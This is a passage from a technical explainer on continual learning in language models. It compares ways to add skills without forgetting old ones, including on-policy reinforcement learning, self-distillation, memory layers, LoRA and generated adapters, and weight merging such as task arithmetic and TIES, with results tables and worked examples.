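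The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for changes in one weight that offset changes in the other. A's output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it stays the same if w₂ falls by as much as w₁ rises. The full Fisher matrix includes this relationship. With it, the penalty becomes (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and training reaches (3, −1). But the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights.

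*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, rates the storage needs of penalty methods as low and those of replay as high. That is true when replay keeps a large archive of old examples, but self-generated replay needs no archive. Basic EWC, a penalty method, stores two extra numbers for every weight, which triples the size of the model file.

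### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy training can reduce forgetting without any old data. Its reinforcement learning form needs only questions and a way to score the model's answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change in scores on older tests. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but with substantial losses on the older tests, especially after training on mathematics.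 The trade-off for SFT was no better in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) at Princeton independently reached the same result in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't been trained on, as well as on mathematics and safety. The SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. The table shows their results for the two largest models, in percentage points. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved.

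| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tasks | RL: gain | RL: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

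SFT did better on instruction following, so reinforcement learning isn't always better at teaching the new task. But SFT could severely damage old skills. Before the Llama model was trained on Countdown, judges preferred its conversational answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That rate fell to 0% after SFT on supplied answers, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

Both groups looked for the cause. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning pushes the model away from wrong answers, and it often includes a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained only on the model's correct answers, and forgetting stayed low. When they added wrong answers to training on someone else's examples, the results were close to SFT's. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and got similar results in all but one setting. The best remaining explanation is the source of the answers, which in reinforcement learning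 is the model itself.

The answers also have to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when a model trained for two passes on correct answers it had produced before training. Generating a fresh set at the start of each pass largely prevented the forgetting, and takes less compute than generating answers at every step. In a simulation with simple probability curves, on-policy training still began to damage the old distribution when the new target was far enough from it. It also did worse than SFT on varied examples in the twenty-fact study.

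### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training forgets less because it reaches a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. They studied this with a small network that had to name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many different answers were correct.

Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network initially gives 60% to "4", 20% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. Training on its own correct answers removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio between "4" and "0", so they end up at 75% and 25%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. An SFT dataset that labels every picture of an even digit "0" would also allow a perfect score on the task, but the network would have to give "0" 100%, and the divergence would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

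Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores converges to the perfect solution nearest to the starting model. The proof assumes a mathematical property that neural networks don't generally have, so the result is only suggestive for real models.

Their small network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, so they could measure how much of that skill it lost. They calculated the KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the digit task alone. A curve fitted to this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse. One that scaled each change by the weight's Fisher importance, as EWC does, accounted for only 58%.

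Training on SFT labels built to keep the network as close as possible to its original probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close matters more than the choice of algorithm. If the relationship between closeness and forgetting held generally, a developer could estimate the damage from an update without testing any old skills.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. R² fell to 0.71 in the experiments with Qwen. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, which is roughly comparable to an R² of 0.27 (0.52 squared).

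Part of the difference may come from how Chen and colleagues pooled their results. Countdown training often produced divergences in the hundreds, while the general-knowledge task produced divergences below 50, so a single line would fit both badly. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. But some of their results contradict the rule within a single task. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it learned from another model's answers, its divergence was higher, at 9.2, but it lost only 11.9 points. A large divergence is still a useful warning, but old skills need to be tested even when the divergence is small.

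### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. For many skills, such as writing a good discharge letter, a developer has examples of good work but no reliable automatic score. Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced in January 2026, turns such examples into on-policy training. The same model plays both teacher and student:

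1. The training program selects a question and an expert's answer to it.
2. The student, which has only the question in its context, writes its own answer.
3. The teacher, which has both the question and the expert's answer in its context, gives probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, using a KL error.
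5. The program updates the teacher's weights, which are a running average of the student's, and selects the next question.

The method works only if the expert's answer makes the teacher better than the student. In a test of choosing the correct software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone, as the student, and 100% with an expert's answer in its context, as the teacher. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the SFT-trained model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

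The researchers then taught one copy of this model to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order. With SFT, each skill declined once training moved to the next, whereas with self-distillation the model learned all three and largely kept its earlier skills. One such run shows that skills can accumulate over three rounds, though the researchers acknowledge that some older abilities are still partly lost.

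Self-distillation also helped the model use new facts. The group trained it on material about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. After self-distillation, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid, compared with 80% after SFT.

The benefit of self-distillation depends on model size, because small models make poor use of an example in their context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation scored lower than SFT at 3 billion weights, but it scored 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT.

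The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text", even though the student has no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly prevents this. More seriously, the method has trouble making large changes in how a model answers. The researchers had little success teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so.

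A related method replaces the expert's answer with feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% on a set of programming problems with this method, compared with 41.2% with reinforcement learning from scores alone.

### Damage to thinking models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues at Princeton reported that self-distillation can harm thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They used it to train five such models on mathematics problems, with full written solutions in the teacher's context. All five then scored lower on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while that of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights fell only from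 61.2% to 60.4%.

The extra context appears to cause the damage. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger model that saw only the problem, its score rose to 39.2%. When the larger model also saw the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. The damage was greatest when the models had room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the retrained models did as well as the originals or better, but with a limit of 32,000 or more, they at best matched the originals.

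A thinking model often succeeds by rechecking an early step and trying another. A teacher that already has the solution in its context gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "hmm", which introduce these second attempts, so the student learns to use them less. Kaur and colleagues found fewer signs of checking and backtracking in the retrained models' answers, even after adjusting for the answers being shorter.

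This seems to conflict with the January results, in which self-distillation raised an OLMo thinking model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. But the medical examples contained no written reasoning, so the teacher was given much less of the solution. Kaur and colleagues likewise found less damage when the teacher received only the final answer. Turning off the long reasoning during training also preserved Qwen3-4B's average score but didn't raise it. A developer who uses this method on a thinking model should test it on hard problems with a high token limit, since short tests can show an improvement while long reasoning gets worse.

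### Separate memory

Some researchers have changed the network's design to give new learning its own part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a model with a memory layer, a large table of trainable entries of which each token uses only a few. Their method finds the entries that the new text uses unusually often compared with the original training text, then trains those entries and freezes the rest of the model.

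In a test that taught new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights, performance on an older set of questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. However, few released models have the memory layer that the sparse memory method needs, and learning a fact is a narrower test than learning a skill.

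*Titans* (2024), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google, adds a small memory network M whose weights keep updating after the main training ends, as the model reads. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and a gradient step reduces the error ‖M(k) − v‖². Unexpected text produces a large error and so a large update, while a separate control gradually erases old contents. The largest version had 760 million weights. The memory resets with each new text, so the model can handle a very long document but doesn't carry a new skill over to the next user.

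*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and other Google researchers, extends the idea to a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to the current text, and slow ones hold information for longer. The researchers tested the design, called Hope, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Google's "sleep" phase comes from the same line of research.

There is little independent evidence for these designs. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt Titans without access to Google's code in *Titans Revisited* (2025). Adding the memory improved results over versions that used only attention, the standard way for a language model to use earlier text, but the complete system didn't always beat established alternatives.

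### Long sequences and large models

The longest sequences of skills tested in language models are four tasks with digits in a network with 2 million weights and three skills in a model with 7 billion. A model that received a new skill every week would be updated 52 times a year, and small losses could add up. In Cho and colleagues' best result from combining four replayed tasks, Qwen3-4B kept 96.0% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks after one update. If every update lost 4% of the remaining correct answers and restored none, the model would keep about two thirds of the original ones after ten updates. Later updates might do less damage or recover some answers, but the October 2026 paper reports training on only one new task at a time.

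The largest model in these tests has 14 billion weights, apart from InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion. An outside estimate puts Gemini 3 Pro at about a trillion. Results from small models are mixed on what would happen at that size. The advantage of self-distillation grew with model size, but *RL's Razor* found no improvement in the SFT trade-off between 3 and 14 billion weights.

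None of these studies has compared replay, on-policy training and separate memory on the same long sequence of tasks. Such a comparison would also have to check whether the model can still learn new skills. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, standard networks lost that ability only gradually, over many tasks, so a test with three skills would probably end too soon to detect the loss.

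## Storing a skill in a small set of added weights

Replay and on-policy training limit the damage from changing weights that older skills also use. An adapter leaves those weights frozen and stores the new skill in a small set of added weights. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

### From added modules to LoRA

Neil Houlsby and colleagues at Google introduced adapters for language models in 2019. They inserted two small modules into each layer of a model. Each module compresses the numbers passing through the layer into a much shorter list and then expands it again. Fine-tuning trains the modules and leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged.

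The modules slow the model down, because the computer has to run them one after another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, timed GPT-2 on a single text of 128 tokens. It took 19.8 milliseconds without the modules and 25.8 with them. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds nothing for the model to run in sequence. For a frozen weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and replaces W with

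W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α is a constant that scales the change. Training adjusts only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before.

Suppose r = 1, B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Their product is a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The six numbers in B and A determine all nine in the product, but every row is a multiple of A. Each increase of one in r adds another matrix of this kind to the sum. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning needs only a few such matrices. In one of their tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 91.3 on a set of language tasks when they trained 4.7 million adapter weights, compared with 91.1 when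 they trained all the model's weights.

### The size of an adapter

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in each of its two matrices, A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original matrix. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 128 × 131,072, or about 16.8 million weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 34 MB. A model of these dimensions has about 7 billion weights and fills 14 GB, so the adapter is roughly 400 times smaller.

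Hu and colleagues added rank-4 updates to two matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred customised versions took 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB.

Training an adapter also takes less memory, because the computer doesn't have to store gradients and running averages for the frozen weights. For GPT-3, the memory needed fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The reduction in computation is smaller. John Schulman calculated it in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, ordinary training uses N² multiplications for each of three operations: calculating the output, passing the error back to the previous layer, and calculating the gradient for the matrix. LoRA skips the third operation but adds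 6Nr multiplications for A and B. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA uses 67% as many multiplications as ordinary training.

### Attaching, removing and serving adapters

An adapter is currently the closest thing to an installable skill. It is a separate file that a developer can send to anyone with the same base model, keep in several versions, and delete if it causes trouble. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people share a growing number of trained LoRA modules on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Customers can sometimes use LoRA on closed models too. According to Transformer, Google's Vertex AI platform lets them tune Gemini this way, although Google keeps the base weights.

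One way to run a model with an adapter is to add (α/r)BA to W in advance. The model then runs as fast as it does without the adapter. To switch tasks, the operator subtracts that product and adds another. But a server usually processes many users' requests in a batch, and requests that need different versions of W can't share a calculation.

The other way is to keep the adapters separate. For a request x that needs adapter number i, the server calculates

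W·x + (α/r)·Bᵢ·Aᵢ·x

The first term uses the same W for everyone, so the server computes it for the whole batch at once. Only the small second term differs between users. Punica, a system from 2023, worked this way, and Thinking Machines points out that the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now support this too. S-LoRA was built to serve thousands of adapters at the same time. About 290 adapters of 34 MB each fit in 10 GB of memory, whereas each complete fork would need its own 14 GB.

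With the adapter attached, the model can forget old skills like any fine-tuned model, as happened in the experiments at Meta and by Marek and colleagues. But removing the adapter restores those skills, and an operator can limit the loss by attaching the adapter only for requests that need the new skill.

### Why an adapter needs its own base model

An adapter stores a change, so its effect depends on the weights it is added to. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) solve task A, and an adapter that adds (2, −2) changes them to (3, −1), which solves both A and B. The weights (0, 2) also solve task A. Adding the same adapter to them gives (2, 0), which still solves A but outputs 2 on task B, where the target is 3. The adapter therefore adds task B to only one of the two base networks.

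In a large model, matrix A picks out certain patterns in a layer's activity and matrix B adds others. A differently trained model uses different patterns for the same purposes, and its weight matrices may have different dimensions. An updated release of the same model also has different weights, although an adapter may still work after a small update. When its supplier changes the model, a company with a hundred adapters therefore has to retest all of them, and may have to retrain them unless it can convert them for the new weights.

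### How much an adapter can hold

Dan Biderman and colleagues stated the usual view in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. With very large datasets, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the base model's abilities.

Thinking Machines studied when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on two collections of example answers, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then slowed down, apparently because they had reached their capacity. Adapters with lower ranks slowed down sooner.

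LoRA did this well only with suitable settings. It needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and it had to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. In the Thinking Machines tests, an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward one with 240 million. Some of the disagreement about LoRA may come from these choices. Covering every matrix also makes the adapter larger. For Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16, such an adapter has about 44 million weights, or 88 MB.

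The text in a typical training set carries about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't already predict. If each added weight stores 2 bits, an adapter with 16.8 million weights could memorise roughly 34 million tokens. Learning a skill should take less capacity than memorising the examples, because the model doesn't have to reproduce them word for word.

Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, and doubts that any manageable number of them could turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. The comparison is fair when an adapter of fixed size has to store a very large body of new material. But a higher rank gives the adapter more room, and Thinking Machines found that most fine-tuning datasets fit comfortably.

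Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity than supervised training. If a program marks each answer only right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits in total. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, and such adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, small adapters and full fine-tuning both led the model to check its work and backtrack.

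### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how far an adapter can shrink. A rank-1 LoRA adapter still needs thousands of weights for each matrix, because A and B must be as long as the matrix is wide and high. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes its patterns from the base model instead of learning them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

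U, Σ and V come from a standard calculation that breaks W into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest patterns. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Every matrix in the model can share these numbers, so 13 of them, stored in 26 bytes, can alter the whole network.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and the average covers GSM8K and five harder tests.

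| Trained numbers | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The first and last rows come from another group's experiments, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The GSM8K result is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests, because elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which would make the gain from 13 numbers 15 points instead of less than 4.

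Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size. From the 76% baseline, it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supplied answer contains many details that don't matter for the task, such as its wording, and the model can't distinguish them from the useful parts. A right-or-wrong score contains less information, but all of it is relevant to the task.

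### Adding a skill or bringing one out

The update's thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, the size of about 26 letters of text, so they can't contain a method for solving word problems. Nearly everything the retrained model uses to solve them must already be in the base model, and the update only makes the model use it more often. GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model's weights probably has a similar explanation.

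Differences between model families support this reading. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models at every size tested, and Qwen's developers had trained it on material that improves mathematics. Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers. Larger models also needed smaller updates, as one would expect if they already contained more of the skill. Reinforcement learning also has to start from some success, because if the base model never answers a problem correctly, every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

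The gain can still be real, because the adapter's thirteen numbers are too few to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because the fewer bits a successful update contains, the tighter the mathematical guarantee that its success extends to new problems. However, the update's small size doesn't rule out that the base model saw similar problems in its original training.

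If a skill means performance on unseen problems, then a model that solves more of them has gained a skill, wherever the ability came from. But where it came from matters when someone wants to copy the skill. Sending a tiny adapter is enough when the receiving model already has almost everything the skill requires, but the adapter would do nothing for a base model that lacked the underlying ability. An adapter that teaches a new fact has to contain the information itself. For example, no amount of prompting or reward could have brought out the melting point of zorvathine, because O'Neill and colleagues invented it.

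### Adapters written by another network

Training an ordinary adapter requires examples and some computing time for every new skill. For AI agents, *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) generates demonstrations from a skill file and trains a separate adapter on them. *SkillMem* (2026) used this method for comparison and trained each skill's adapter for 200 steps at rank 16.

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another, can produce an adapter without separate training. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) described an early version for Houlsby-style adapters. The Tokyo company Sakana AI has since built two hypernetworks for LoRA. One of them, *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), takes a short description of a task and outputs an adapter for it.

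Text-to-LoRA trained its hypernetwork in two ways. The first trained it to reproduce a library of existing adapters, and its copies matched the originals' performance on benchmarks. The second attached each generated adapter to the base model, measured the error on the task's examples, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce it. A hypernetwork trained the second way could also produce adapters for tasks outside its training, and the Text-to-LoRA poster reports that these adapters improved as the number of training tasks rose. A short task description can't contain much new information, though, so they probably depend on what the base model and the hypernetwork have already learned.

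*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) converts a whole document into a rank-8 adapter, so that a model can answer questions about the document without having it in context. The frozen base model processes the document, and a hypernetwork with 309 million weights turns the recorded activity from every layer into the adapter. Training resembles self-distillation, with the document in the teacher's context and only the adapter attached to the student. However, training adjusts the hypernetwork rather than the student, and the hypernetwork has to work for any document.

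The natural comparison is an adapter distilled separately for each document. The table shows results for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from long documents. Each score is a fraction of the same model's score with the document in context.

| Method | Score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
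| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

Distillation on the test question shows roughly what an adapter of this kind can achieve, but it isn't practical because nobody knows the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation on hundreds or thousands of generated questions would overtake Doc-to-LoRA but need even more time.

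Storing a procedure in an adapter is a harder test than storing facts from a document. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns skill files into adapters for Qwen3-8B, and tests it on household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. The table gives the share of tasks completed in settings that appeared in training and in settings that did not.

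| Method | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Skill file in context | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Separately trained adapter for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% |

LatentSkill's lead over ordinary adapters owes a lot to its training. Its hypernetwork was first trained on about 171,000 skill files, while the separate adapters were trained on just 237 recorded household tasks, divided among them. The adapters would probably have done better with more examples per skill. Even with so few, they beat LatentSkill on some tasks, such as those that involved heating something, where they completed 56.3% in familiar settings compared with LatentSkill's 43.8%. The tested skills also appear to be the ones used in the hypernetwork's final training, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would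 handle a new skill file.

A hypernetwork is fast once trained, but training it takes a lot of computation. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. No earlier hypernetwork of this kind had served a model with more than 14 billion. The team trained it on small models first, then spent about three days on 64 H200 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours, fitting it to the large one. Earlier document hypernetworks each worked with only one base model, so a new base model meant repeating the full training. In this one, over 90% of the weights are independent of the base model.

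With a generated adapter, DeepSeek correctly predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% without it. The benefit nearly vanished at 8,192 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy with the adapter fell to between 22% and 25%, far below the unmodified model's. The hypernetwork was trained only on documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Devine and colleagues work for Interval, the company that developed the hypernetwork. They have so far tested only how well the model reproduces a document when given the correct preceding text at every step. It is still unknown whether the model can use the document for a task.

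Generated adapters let a developer keep a skill as text and convert it to weights only when needed. To correct the skill, the developer edits the text and generates a new adapter. *vSFT* (2026) applies this to an agent that updates its weights in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments. *LatentSkill* mentions another advantage, that the instructions no longer appear as readable text in the prompt. This may not keep them secret, since *From LoRA to Language* (2026) is about recovering skill documents from adapters.

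### Choosing among many adapters

A system with hundreds of adapters has to choose the right one for each request. Sometimes this is easy, such as when each customer has a single adapter. Otherwise, a program called a router chooses the adapter, for example by comparing the request with a description of each one.

Experiments on adapters often leave out the step of choosing which adapter to use. In *Skill-to-LoRA* the benchmark identifies the skill, and *LatentSkill* also assumes a correct choice. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit for a system that has to choose. Suppose a router picked the right LatentSkill adapter for 90% of the household tasks in familiar settings, and a wrong adapter did no harm. The success rate would fall from 74.3% to 0.9 × 74.3 + 0.1 × 43.6, or 71.2%. A wrong adapter may well do harm, however, because it changes the model's behaviour in ways unrelated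 to the request.

Even a perfect router fails if a task needs two adapters and the router can choose only one. Suppose a law firm has one adapter for reviewing contracts and another for Portuguese, and a client sends a contract in Portuguese. The system could translate the contract with one adapter and review the translation with the other, but the review would miss any problem that depends on the original wording. Training an adapter for every pair of skills soon becomes impractical, because 100 skills make 4,950 pairs.

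Training one adapter also does not improve the others. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, giving each task its own weights prevents interference but weakens the transfer of knowledge between tasks. For example, training the contract adapter does not improve the Portuguese one, even where both need the same legal vocabulary.

Some methods use several adapters at once, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats such mixtures as a field of their own. The simplest method is to add the adapters together, a form of weight merging. According to *LatentSkill*, this can exaggerate whatever the skills have in common. If one adapter consists of a shared part s and a special part a, and the other of s and b, their sum is 2s + a + b. Halving the sum restores s to its proper strength but leaves only half of a and half of b. *LatentSkill* addresses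 this by splitting the skill files into components, generating an adapter for each, and adding the shared one only once. Someone has to identify the shared components first, which is feasible for a written procedure but much harder for an adapter trained on examples.

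## Combining separately trained skills by merging weights

Weight merging is meant to combine separately trained skills in a single set of weights by arithmetic. If this works, a law firm with one adapter for contracts and another for Portuguese doesn't have to choose between them. Merging takes very little computation, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the original. However, the two skills may need different values for the same weight, which makes them difficult to combine.

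### Adding task vectors

The basic method, task arithmetic, comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It adds the skills' task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus base weights) to the base model's weights:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

where λ sets the strength of the change. With one skill and λ = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With n skills and λ = 1/n, it gives the plain average of the n fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out examples, so merging needs some test data for the skills even though it needs no training data.

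Researchers fine-tuned separate copies of CLIP, an image-recognition model, on eight tasks such as classifying traffic signs and satellite pictures, with one copy for each task. Merging two copies kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. These percentages make merging look more effective than it was, because CLIP could already do the tasks to some extent. The largest version averaged 64.8% before fine-tuning and 94.0% after it, so an unmodified copy would have reached about 69% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy.

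Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and made it only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The CLIP task vectors were nearly orthogonal, except for those of similar tasks such as reading different kinds of digits. But orthogonal weight changes don't guarantee that skills stay separate, because O'Neill and colleagues saw severe forgetting with adapters that barely overlapped. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of task arithmetic to "weight disentanglement", meaning that each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task and has little effect on others. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task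 Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a similar pattern inside the network, where adding two task vectors produces activity close to the sum of what each produces separately.

### Why averaged weights can still work

Averaging the weights of two networks that both solve a task can produce a network that fails. For example, suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, so its output is w₂ × w₁ × x, and the task is to output x. The weights (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25) both solve the task. Their average, (1.025, 1.025), multiplies the input by 1.05, which is nearly right. The weights (−1.25, −0.8) also solve the task, but averaging them with (1.25, 0.8) gives (0, 0), so the network outputs zero for every input.

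Researchers call two networks linearly mode-connected if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. With an input of 1 and squared error, the barrier is about 0.003 for the first pair of solutions and 1 for the second.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that networks can often be averaged without losing accuracy if they share the early part of their training. Averaging usually lowers accuracy when the networks had different starting weights. Models fine-tuned from one base share all of the base's training, so they are good candidates for merging.

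Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured the barriers between LoRA specialists for Qwen3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights. The barriers grew as the specialists trained for longer, but stayed below 0.35 even when they trained for five times as many steps as is best for a single specialist. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate, but if the error is the usual negative log-probability, a rise of 0.35 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%.

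In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average the weights of several models fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. The average was often more accurate than the individual models and performed better on unfamiliar data. Each task vector contains a useful part that all the models share and an accidental part that depends on the settings and the order of the examples. Averaging k models keeps the shared part and, if the accidental parts are independent, reduces the variance of the accidental part to 1/k of its value in a single model. A "greedy soup" adds one model at a time and keeps it only if the average then scores better on held-out examples.

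With eight different skills, however, plain averaging shrinks each task vector to an eighth of its original size. A larger λ reverses some of that shrinkage but also increases any interference.

### Two skills that change the same weight

Suppose a model has three weights. Skill 1 has the task vector (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and skill 2 has (0.6, 0.7, −0.05). Their average is (0.7, 0.1, 0.025). The average preserves most of both skills' changes to the first weight, but their changes to the second nearly cancel.

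TIES, a method that Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with such conflicts in three steps:

1. Set the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. Here this removes the third entry of each, leaving (0.8, −0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.7, 0).
2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding the remaining entries. For the second weight, −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the entries with the chosen sign. The first weight gets (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The second gets 0.7, because only skill 2 has a positive entry there.

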